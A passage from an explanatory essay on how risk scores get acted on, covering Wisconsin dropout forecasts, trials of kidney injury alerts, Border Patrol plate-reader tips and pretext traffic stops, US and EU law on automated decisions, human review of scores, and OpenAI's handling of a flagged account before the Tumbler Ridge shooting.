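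A gain of 4.8 points would be large for a coloured mark, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval is so wide that the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The study included only districts that logged in to see the scores at least once a year, so schools that never looked at the list cannot explain the uncertain result.

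The comparison also measures only the effect of the colour, not of the whole system. A counsellor who reads the list carefully may treat the last red student and the first yellow one alike. The two would then graduate at similar rates even if the list was useful. A counsellor with time for only 20 students may instead help a red student in place of a yellow one. The red student's gain would then raise the estimate even if the school had gained nothing overall. Records of who received which help would resolve this, but they do not exist.

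Randomised trials of similar systems have been too short to measure graduation. In the largest, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states started using an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, with no effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure. The schools had considerable trouble putting the system into practice.

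### Helping schools instead of flagged students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed forecasts about individual students. They trained one model on all the features and another only on features of the school and district, such as average mathematics scores, spending per student and local income. They used each model to select the 11 percent of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating, from about 40,000 whose records were not used in training. Of the students selected using all the features, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those selected using only school and district features.

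The model with individual features was better at finding students who would not graduate, but the researchers argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade, so 11 percent is about 7,150. Helping that many students from either list would produce about 360 more graduates, because neither list contains many students who are almost certain to graduate without help.

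This conclusion assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If help instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate, whoever the student was, the individual list would yield about 350 more graduates and the school list about 290, so the individual forecasts would be somewhat useful. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help might also work better for the students on the school list, who had better attendance and test scores and so were closer to graduating. Nobody has measured how much help affects either group.

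Forecasts about schools also allow responses that a list of names does not, such as smaller classes and better buildings for a whole school, and no student gets a red mark. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of the students who leave without a diploma, so such measures would be aimed at relatively few schools. About 70 percent of students at those five schools graduate on time, a rate similar to that of students with red marks. More than two-thirds are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualify for free or cheaper school meals. Juan Perdomo told The Markup that a system based on schools and districts "provides a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

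That is a good argument for deciding on the response before building the model, but it is not evidence that the response would work, because the study did not test smaller classes or any other help for schools. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding measures that reliably change students' lives, not finding the students.

Choosing by school would also miss struggling students in successful schools. About 10 percent of students in the test group were not on the school list even though the individual model predicted they had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Their schools have fewer students in difficulty, so staff may have more time to help them. Choosing by school works because Wisconsin is highly segregated by income and race, so the researchers warn against applying it without further study to somewhere as different as New York City.

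### Kidney alerts that are almost always right

In Wisconsin, the forecast was uncertain and the response to it was unrecorded, so it is hard to know which was at fault. Research on kidney alerts avoids part of this problem. *Acute kidney injury* is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It occurs in about 15 percent of hospital patients, usually has no symptoms, and often goes unrecorded. Patients with it are nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital.

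The alerts in these trials follow a laboratory rule that detects a kidney injury that has already begun, rather than a learned forecast of one. The rule uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. It is met if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or reaches 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. In the largest trial, only 11 of 6,030 patients turned out not to have a kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. False alarms therefore can't be the reason if such an alert doesn't help patients.

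F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist, and his colleagues ran their first randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania with 2,393 patients. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes how the system paged the patient's doctor and pharmacist, with a link to treatment guidelines. Doctors did not change how they managed the kidney injury, and the patients did no better.

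Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a more insistent version at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. A pop-up appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's chart. Once that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up stopped for 48 hours. It let the person add kidney injury to the patient's list of problems and linked to a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans, but it did not recommend any treatment. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the computer logged the alert without showing it.

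Doctors noticed the alerts. They recorded the injury for 70 percent of patients with alerts and 63 percent of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often for patients with alerts. But within 14 days, the injury had worsened, or the patient had needed dialysis or died, in 21.3 percent of cases with alerts and 20.9 percent of those without. In both groups, 8.9 percent of patients died.

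### More deaths at two hospitals

Death rates with and without the alert were equal overall, but they differed at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6 percent), compared with 33 of 386 without them (8.6 percent). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The alert's effect was otherwise similar for men and women, for Black and other patients, at different ages, and inside and outside intensive care.

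The researchers had planned to compare hospitals but grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result is still hard to dismiss. Its p-value is 0.003, and adjusting for how ill the patients were reduces the increase in the risk of death from 82 to 58 percent. In the two years before the trial, 8.6 percent of similar patients at those hospitals had died, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low.

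Wilson and colleagues could not find the cause. They suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, but the data did not support this. They suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted staff from more important work, or pushed doctors to act when no action was needed. Larger hospitals may also have better safeguards against mistakes such as a wrong dose.

The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they considered the alert to pose minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong. Their evidence of harm is not conclusive, but it is a strong reason to run a trial before introducing even an alert that only informs.

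### Naming the medicines, then sending advice

The next trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested a pop-up alert that gave doctors something specific to do. It enrolled patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of medicine that may harm the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, drugs that block a hormone system controlling blood pressure, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The pop-up named the medicines, prompted the doctor to consider whether the patient needed them, and linked to the screen for stopping them.

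*Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) describes the KAT-AKI trial, in which people wrote the advice. When the computer detected a kidney injury, it alerted a "kidney action team" of a doctor and a pharmacist, who sent recommendations for that patient within an hour. These covered tests, fluids, potassium, the acidity of the blood and medicines. The trial took place at seven hospitals in two health systems, and Wilson was among the researchers.

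The table compares the three trials. Where it gives two percentages, the first is for patients whose doctors received the message and the second is for usual care.

| | Bare alert (2021) | Alert naming medicines (2023) | Specialist advice (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,030 | 5,060 | 4,003 |
| Change in care | Recorded the injury: 70% v 63% | Stopped a named medicine within a day: 61.1% v 55.9% | Carried out a recommendation within a day: 34% v 24% |
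| Worse injury, dialysis or death | 21.3% v 20.9% | 23.1% v 25.3% | No significant difference |
| Deaths | 8.9% v 8.9% | 10.0% v 11.2% | No reduction |

The figures for how often doctors followed the specialists' advice come from Rethinking Clinical Trials, which summarises the series.

The alert that named medicines has the most favourable figures, but its advantage over the bare alert is smaller when only the four teaching hospitals where it ran are compared. There, the bare alert had been associated with a 3 percent lower risk of the main outcome, compared with 8 percent for the alert naming medicines, and chance could explain both reductions. The later trial also took place during the pandemic and included only patients on certain medicines. None of the three trials randomly assigned similar patients to different kinds of message, so they can't show which kind is best.

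One group seemed to benefit from the second alert. Among the 3,298 patients taking proton pump inhibitors, 27 percent with the alert had a bad outcome, compared with 31 percent without it (p = 0.02). Wilson and colleagues had planned to analyze this group separately, but it was one of three such groups, which makes a chance finding more likely. The alert raised the share who stopped the drug from 17 to 22 percent. To explain the whole benefit, stopping the drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome in about four of every five extra patients who stopped, which is hard to believe. The researchers estimate that it accounted for only about 11 percent of the benefit. The rest came from something else the doctors did, or from luck.

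Wilson and colleagues wanted to include the two non-teaching hospitals, with a separate safety check there. Their ethics board refused, although the first results from the teaching hospitals showed no sign of harm. The trial therefore could not show whether a more specific alert would be safe in the hospitals where the bare alert had seemed dangerous.

### A forecast that called in a specialist

By the time creatinine rises, the kidneys are already injured, and it may be too late for advice to help. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, July 2026) reports a trial that used a machine-learning model to act earlier. The model continually updates a patient's risk from laboratory results and vital signs. The trial enrolled 180 patients at the University of Chicago's hospital who had a raised risk but no sign of injury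 yet. A kidney specialist visited half of them within six hours and spoke to their doctors. The others saw a specialist only if their doctors asked for one.

The forecast performed as its developers expected. They had calculated that about 12 percent of such patients would develop moderate or severe kidney injury, and 16 percent did. But the early visits did not lower the rate of injury. Of the patients who had an early visit, 42 percent developed kidney injury of any severity and eight died in hospital, compared with 36 percent and six deaths among the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

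The doctors in charge often did not follow the specialists' advice. After early visits, they fully carried out 41 percent of recommendations about medicines, fluids and blood pressure support. In the usual-care group, they fully carried out 68 percent, but there were only 22 recommendations. Churpek and colleagues suggest that advice may seem less urgent before the patient has an injury. Jay Koyner, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that there were "lots of missed opportunities to intervene".

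The researchers say their result should not count as a failure of risk scores, and that hospitals should build such scores into responses that reliably change care. The first claim is fair, because the model ranked and counted patients about as well as promised. The recommendation to hospitals assumes that the advice would have worked if doctors had followed it, which the trial did not show. The trial was also so small that it had a good chance of detecting a reduction in moderate and severe injuries only if the visits prevented about 60 percent of them.

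### Why a correct warning can fail

A warning can fail because nobody takes notice of it, because the people who notice cannot act on it, or because the action does not work. Each problem has a different remedy, and a more accurate forecast would not solve any of them. If a warning helps only through one action, its effect is

change in outcome = extra people who get the action × effect of the action on each

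In the 2023 trial, the alert led doctors to stop a medicine for about 5 more patients in every 100. Suppose that stopping it cut a patient's risk of a bad outcome from 25 to 15 percent, a large effect. The alert would then prevent about 0.5 bad outcomes per 100 patients (5 × 0.10). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a reduction of 3.6 per 100, so it could have missed even a large benefit from stopping the medicine, because the alert changed treatment for so few patients.

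**Alert fatigue** is the tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many. Doctors in the 2021 trial could have developed it, since the computer generated 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient, counting the silent ones. But the evidence that it explains the results is weak. The alert's effect did not fade over the months of either trial. In 2023, doctors who had already seen many of the alerts responded about as well as those who had seen few. The number of other alerts doctors received did not explain the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals either. Fatigue is still possible, since doctors may have been tired of pop-ups before the trials began. A hospital could test this by randomly reducing the number of alerts.

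A hospital could also show alerts only for patients who are likely to benefit. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes a later analysis of the Pennsylvania trial that estimated the alert's effect on different patients. Older patients, women and those with lower starting creatinine seemed most likely to benefit, perhaps because their injuries develop slowly and are easier to miss. The trial found no benefit overall, so this is a reason to test alerts in those groups.

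**Capacity to respond** means having the staff, time, authority and instructions to act. In KAT-AKI, specialists wrote the advice, but the patient's own doctors had to carry it out, and they did so about a third of the time. Even obviously very ill patients often do not get all the recommended care. *Implementation of the kidney protection strategy in critically ill patients* followed 258 intensive care patients with moderate or severe kidney injury at five European centres, and only 31 percent received the full set of measures. Staff shortages may be one reason, but some patients may also be too ill for doctors to keep their blood pressure up, and doctors may disagree with some of the advice.

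Wisconsin's schools may have had the same difficulty. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the schools lacked the guidance and resources to give effective help to students with a red mark. The problem would be worst in schools with many red marks, where each counsellor has more students to see. To test this, a department could pay for extra counsellors in randomly chosen schools and leave the forecasts unchanged.

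**Lack of an effective treatment** is the hardest problem to fix. Kidney injury has many causes, so a measure that helps one patient may not help another. In the 2023 trial, doctors stopped the blood pressure drugs for 71 percent of patients with the alert and 62 percent of those without it, but there was no sign of benefit. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined an alert with recommended measures for 2,208 patients in Nanjing, China. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injuries, but the patients did no better.

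Changing what doctors do is generally easier than improving patients' health. *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes* cites an overview of computer tools that advise doctors, in which 57 percent of studies found a change in doctors' behaviour and 30 percent found a benefit to patients. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse and with more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. The extra dialysis could mean better care or unnecessary treatment.

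Some kidney injuries seem to be preventable. Churpek and colleagues describe BigpAK-2, an international trial published in 2025 with 1,180 patients who had just had surgery and whose urine tests showed that their kidneys were at risk. A random half was assigned to receive a set of protective measures. Moderate or severe injury developed in 14.4 percent of that half, compared with 22.3 percent under usual care. Staff carried out the full set for 47 percent of the patients assigned to it and for 5 percent of the others. This difference of 42 percentage points is far larger than the 5 to 10 points by which Wilson's later alerts and the specialists' advice changed care. The trial does not show that the same measures would work for everyone a kidney alert identifies, because its patients were all recovering from surgery and staff acted before any injury appeared.

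## What the law lets a score set in motion

A hospital can show an alert to any doctor it chooses, but police need a legal reason before they stop, search or arrest someone. American constitutional law leaves police fairly free to calculate a risk score and mainly restricts what they do with it. European Union law also bans some forecasts and treats some scores as decisions in themselves. Both systems rely on a person to consider the score before anyone acts, but how much that person's judgment adds varies a great deal.

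### From a roadside camera to a traffic stop

The US Border Patrol runs a programme that picks out drivers by where they have been. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, describe it from interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents. It began about ten years ago as a way to catch traffickers of drugs and people, and its cameras now cover roads as far inland as Phoenix and Detroit. A stop comes about in five steps:

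1. Cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph number plates, and software links each plate to a location.
2. An algorithm looks for unusual journeys and flags them for a person to inspect. Short trips to the border region, back roads and rental cars have all attracted suspicion.
3. An agent passes a tip to local police, sometimes in a WhatsApp group.
4. A local officer stops the car for something else, such as speeding, tinted windows or an air freshener that blocks the view.
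5. The officer questions the driver about the trip and looks for grounds to search the car.

Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the stated reason hides the tip. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. He agreed to a search, which turned up nothing illegal, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer estimates it spent $20,000 on lawyers.

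The forecasts draw on financial activity as well as travel. In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026), the news site 404 Media reported that the Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in at least two regions. One of their analysts tipped off the Montana Highway Patrol about Kyle Olson, who was driving home to Wisconsin from a cannabis farm in California. The analyst cited "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", and had also checked Olson's criminal history, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. A sergeant stopped Olson for a partly obstructed number plate. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and prosecutors later added a drug charge over the cannabis in his car. He learned about the tip only because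 his lawyers received a federal document during the case.

Most drivers who are not charged never get such a document. Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties who was stopped on a road trip in September 2025, learned the reason because the officer told her. Stanley (2026) gives her account in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The officer first said that she had spent too long in the left lane. He later said he was with the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns", and he let her see a map of her journeys on his screen. Because the cameras had no record of her in New Orleans, he had doubted that she was coming from there until she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum.

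The story rests on Knowles's memory, and it is unclear which agency's system flagged her. The officer took a missing record as a sign that she was lying, but the cameras don't cover every street, so a missing record is very weak evidence of where a car has been.

### Could a score justify a stop by itself?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. An officer needs *reasonable suspicion* to stop someone briefly. The Supreme Court defined this in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) as specific facts that the officer can state and that point to criminal activity. An officer generally needs *probable cause* to arrest someone or to search a car without consent. This means a fair probability that the person has committed a crime or that the car contains evidence of one. The Court has declined to express either standard as a percentage.

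Some US Supreme Court rulings support the use of scores. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents at Honolulu airport stopped a man who resembled their profile of a drug courier. He had paid $2,100 in cash for two tickets, flown for about 20 hours to spend two days in Miami, and checked no luggage. Each fact was innocent by itself, but the Court held that together they justified the stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy stopped a truck only because a database showed that its owner had no valid licence. The Court accepted the inference that the owner was probably driving.

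In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), by contrast, the Supreme Court rejected a stop based mostly on facts that would describe a very large number of innocent travellers. The officers in *Sokolow* and *Glover* could also tell a judge what they had known, whereas an officer who knows only that a computer rated a car 87 out of 100 has no specific facts to offer. None of these cases involved a computed score, so they apply to one only by analogy. A plausible reading is that the facts behind a score could justify a stop if they were strong enough, but the number alone could not.

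Whether the facts are strong enough depends partly on how rare smuggling is. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 drivers on a highway are carrying contraband. An algorithm flags 80 percent of them and only 1 percent of everyone else:

- Smugglers flagged: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- Other drivers flagged: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- Share of flagged drivers who are smuggling: 80 ÷ 1,079 = 7.4 percent

The Border Patrol has not published real figures, so the ones in this example are invented. The algorithm correctly leaves 99 percent of innocent drivers unflagged, but 93 percent of the drivers it does flag are innocent. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme had found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another region knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone.

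### How a traffic violation avoids the question

Courts rarely have to decide whether such a flag amounts to reasonable suspicion, because of *Whren v. United States* (1996). The Supreme Court held there that a stop is lawful if the officer has probable cause to believe that the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. This standard is easy to meet. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, said in a deposition that there are "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

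A forecast can therefore trigger a traffic stop with almost no legal threshold. Nearly every driver breaks some minor traffic rule, so police can legally stop almost anyone, and they use the forecast to choose whom. If the case reaches court, the judge examines the traffic violation, not the forecast, and may not know that a forecast existed. Hiding a secret source by presenting a case as if it began with ordinary police work is called *parallel construction*. Babb testified that his own reports referred to such tips only as "prior knowledge". Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its cameras.

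Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may stop someone at the request of another police agency if that agency had reasonable suspicion. The Border Patrol could therefore ask for a stop openly and defend its reasons afterwards. But a judge would then have to decide whether an overnight trip to a border town is suspicious, which may be why the agency prefers stops based on traffic violations.

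A pretext such as a broken tail light justifies only the start of the encounter. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Court ruled that police may not prolong a traffic stop to wait for a drug-sniffing dog unless they have reasonable suspicion. To extend the stop, an officer needs the driver's consent or grounds beyond the original traffic violation.

One driver has challenged the system in court and won. In March 2022, Babb stopped Alek Schott, who was driving home to Houston from a business trip, and said Schott had drifted out of his lane. Federal agents had noticed that Schott had spent one night about 80 miles from the border and met a female colleague at a hotel. Schott refused a search. Deputies then brought a dog, and Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) reports that video shows the handler gesturing towards the dog just before it put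 its paws on the truck. The deputies searched for 40 minutes and found nothing, which Babb said happened "nine times out of ten".

Schott's own dashboard camera showed that he had stayed in his lane. On 28 September 2026, a federal jury found the county liable and awarded him $76. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The victory is narrower than it may seem, because if Schott had drifted out of his lane, the initial stop would have been lawful under *Whren* and he could have challenged only what the deputies did next.

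A broader challenge is to searching the data without a warrant. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that a warrantless search of plate-reader records had violated a driver's rights, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). The records came from the network of Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate-reading cameras. *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search* (Runnels, 2026) reports that defence lawyers are asking a federal appeals court to void a conviction on similar grounds. If higher courts agree, police would need a warrant to search a person's travel history, even if that person had committed a traffic violation. Financial records have less protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records their banks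 keep about them.

### The government's case for the programme

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" as well as federal law and the Constitution. It added that the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the country. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports that CBP said of the financial data that it uses "intelligence-informed analysis" to allocate resources and find possible threats. CBP refuses to describe its methods or data sources, saying that disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents.

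A former official made a better argument by comparing the programme to how agents have always worked. They form a hunch about which routes smugglers use, find a legal reason to stop a car, and ask questions. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that plate readers also have uncontroversial uses, such as finding stolen cars. The tip about Olson did lead police to a car with drugs in it.

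But the comparison with hunches leaves out scale. An agent beside a road can watch only the cars that pass, while the algorithm can compare journeys across much of the country. We also can't tell from one successful stop how many other searches found no contraband. The argument for secrecy is reasonable for camera locations and the exact patterns that trigger a flag, because smugglers could use them to avoid detection. It is much weaker for the number of stops and the share that found contraband, because those figures would help judges and legislators far more than smugglers.

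### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

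SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, argued that this rule did not cover it because it only calculated scores and its customers made the decisions. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but treated the details as a trade secret.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected this defence (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also said that SCHUFA's interpretation would create a gap, because the only party that owed the applicant an explanation would be the bank, which would not know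 how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling limits the claim that a forecast and the response to it are separate choices. In the notation used earlier, the scorer computes p and the bank applies a rule, a = π(p). If the bank refuses everyone below a cut-off without considering anything else, the scorer has in practice chosen a by setting p. The scorer then cannot disclaim responsibility for the refusal, even though the bank could change its rule.

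At the same time, the ruling confirms that a score's legal status depends on what the recipient does with it. A score is a decision if a bank follows it almost automatically, but only a piece of information if the bank gives it little weight. A scoring company therefore has a reason to find out how recipients use its scores, and perhaps to set conditions in its contracts. The Court did not define how much reliance counts as "strongly", which leaves national courts to examine how each recipient behaves.

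In February 2025, the Court strengthened the right to an explanation (C-203/22). A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The Court held that the person affected must receive an intelligible account of the procedure actually used, and that a complex formula is not enough.

The GDPR does not apply to police investigating crime. A parallel law, the Law Enforcement Directive, forbids purely automated decisions that seriously affect someone unless national law authorises them with safeguards that include the right to human intervention. Its wording is close enough to the GDPR's that the reasoning in SCHUFA could apply to a score that one agency sends to another, but the court did not decide that.

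### Europe's ban on predicting offenders from profiles

The EU's AI Act restricts police forecasts directly. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automated analysis of personal characteristics or behaviour, including a person's location and movements. According to the preamble, people should be judged on what they have actually done, and details such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car are not enough.

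The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A detective with a witness statement may therefore use software to help weigh the evidence. Having a detective review a profile is not enough without such facts, which must exist independently of the score.

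The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, so it would not normally apply to the burglary maps that police used in Philadelphia. Read literally, it also would not have covered the first version of Chicago's police list, which predicted homicide victims rather than killers.

The Border Patrol's programme would be a harder case. Its flags come from a person's movements, which counts as profiling, and an agent who looks at the same map and agrees with the algorithm adds no new fact. But the preamble exempts customs tools that use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are likely to be, as long as they do not profile individuals. A European agency would probably argue that it was assessing a route and not a driver. That argument would be weak once the agency had tracked one named person's journeys and bank records.

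Police risk assessments that use more than profiling are legal but classed as "high-risk", which adds other duties. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

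These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this type until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on that date in May 2026. The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

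### How often reviewers disagree with a score

All these rules assume that human involvement changes something, but in some systems it barely does. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that an abuser will attack the same woman again, and the risk level affects how much protection she receives. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the computed level about 95 percent of the time.

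American judges have been much more independent. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, which required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. If judges had followed the recommendations, they would have immediately released 90 percent of defendants without a money bond. They released 29 percent this way. The judges had long experience, legal authority and their own views about whom to release, none of which a job-centre clerk could easily match.

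A high rate of disagreement does not mean that review works, and a low rate does not mean that it fails, since reviewers should agree with a score that is right. What matters is the difference between two rates:

- P(override | the score is wrong), which should be high
- P(override | the score is right), which should be low

A clerk who changes 5 percent of scores at random changes right and wrong scores at the same rate, and is useless as a safeguard. In London police tests of live facial recognition, officers caught some of the system's errors but missed many others. The system recognised people rather than forecasting crime, but officers had a similar duty to check its suggestions. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019), who observed six of the tests, counted 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost 4 people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong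 person.

The best evidence for human review comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about possible neglect see a risk score and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records.

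### What makes a review more than a formality

The contrast between Allegheny and the weaker cases suggests that reviewers need information that did not come from the model. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an American immigration officer who testified about a raid based on a lead from software that rates how likely people are to be at an address. The officer did not know what data the rating came from. An officer in that position can follow the rating or ignore it, but cannot check it. The paper also quotes a congressman who said immigration officials told him that officers may disregard a birth certificate if a face-matching app identifies someone as a foreigner. That policy lets reviewers ignore evidence that is better than the app's result.

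Reviewers also need the power to disagree with the score and enough time to do so. European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Token review does not exempt a decision from the article. An agency can make meaningful review easier to verify by requiring a written reason that would make sense to someone who had never seen the score.

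The review also has to come before the harm. Knowles's pamphlet was the kind of independent evidence a reviewer needs, and it worked, but she could produce it only after an armed officer had stopped her. Correcting a score late does little harm if it triggered only a patrol or an offer of help, but after a stop or a search, most of the damage has already been done.

An agency could measure the quality of its reviews by mixing some deliberately wrong scores into the reviewers' workload, counting how many they reject, and intercepting the rest before anyone acts on them. It could also track what happened after each score the reviewers approved. Tracking outcomes for the Border Patrol's tips would require local police to record which traffic stops began with a tip, but officers make whisper stops to keep that out of the record.

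## When a chatbot company flags a user as dangerous

Police forces and schools base their forecasts mostly on records of what people have done. A chatbot company can also read what its users write about their thoughts and plans, and it decides both what its software flags and what happens after a flag.

In June 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned a Canadian teenager's account over violent content but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI now says it would report the account on the same evidence. There is little public information on whether such reports make anyone safer.

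### What happened before the shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

OpenAI gave its account of the earlier ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, just over two weeks after the attack. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described these events:

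1. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account.
2. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.
3. OpenAI banned the account.
4. It did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".
5. After the shooting, it found that she had also used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

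Accounts of the fourth step differ. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, that staff had considered making a police report and decided the chats did not warrant one. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to call the police, but that the company's leaders decided against it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* repeats that report, but it was published by Edelson, a law firm, and is not a neutral source. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that leaders including the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled it.

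Outsiders can't easily judge the decision without the chats. The Journal reported that the chats described gun violence over several days. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

It is also unclear what a report would have achieved. The police already knew the teenager from several mental-health calls, the latest in spring 2025. They had seized guns from the home within the previous two years and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative said the return came about a month before the shooting. If officers had known about the chats, they might have had a stronger case for keeping the guns. But police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, while a court filing reported in November alleges that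 they had returned a gun used in the attack.

In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. They allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations online from November 2025. If the planning began then, OpenAI's reviewers could have been right in June that no attack was imminent, even though the danger was real.

### The same chats under new criteria

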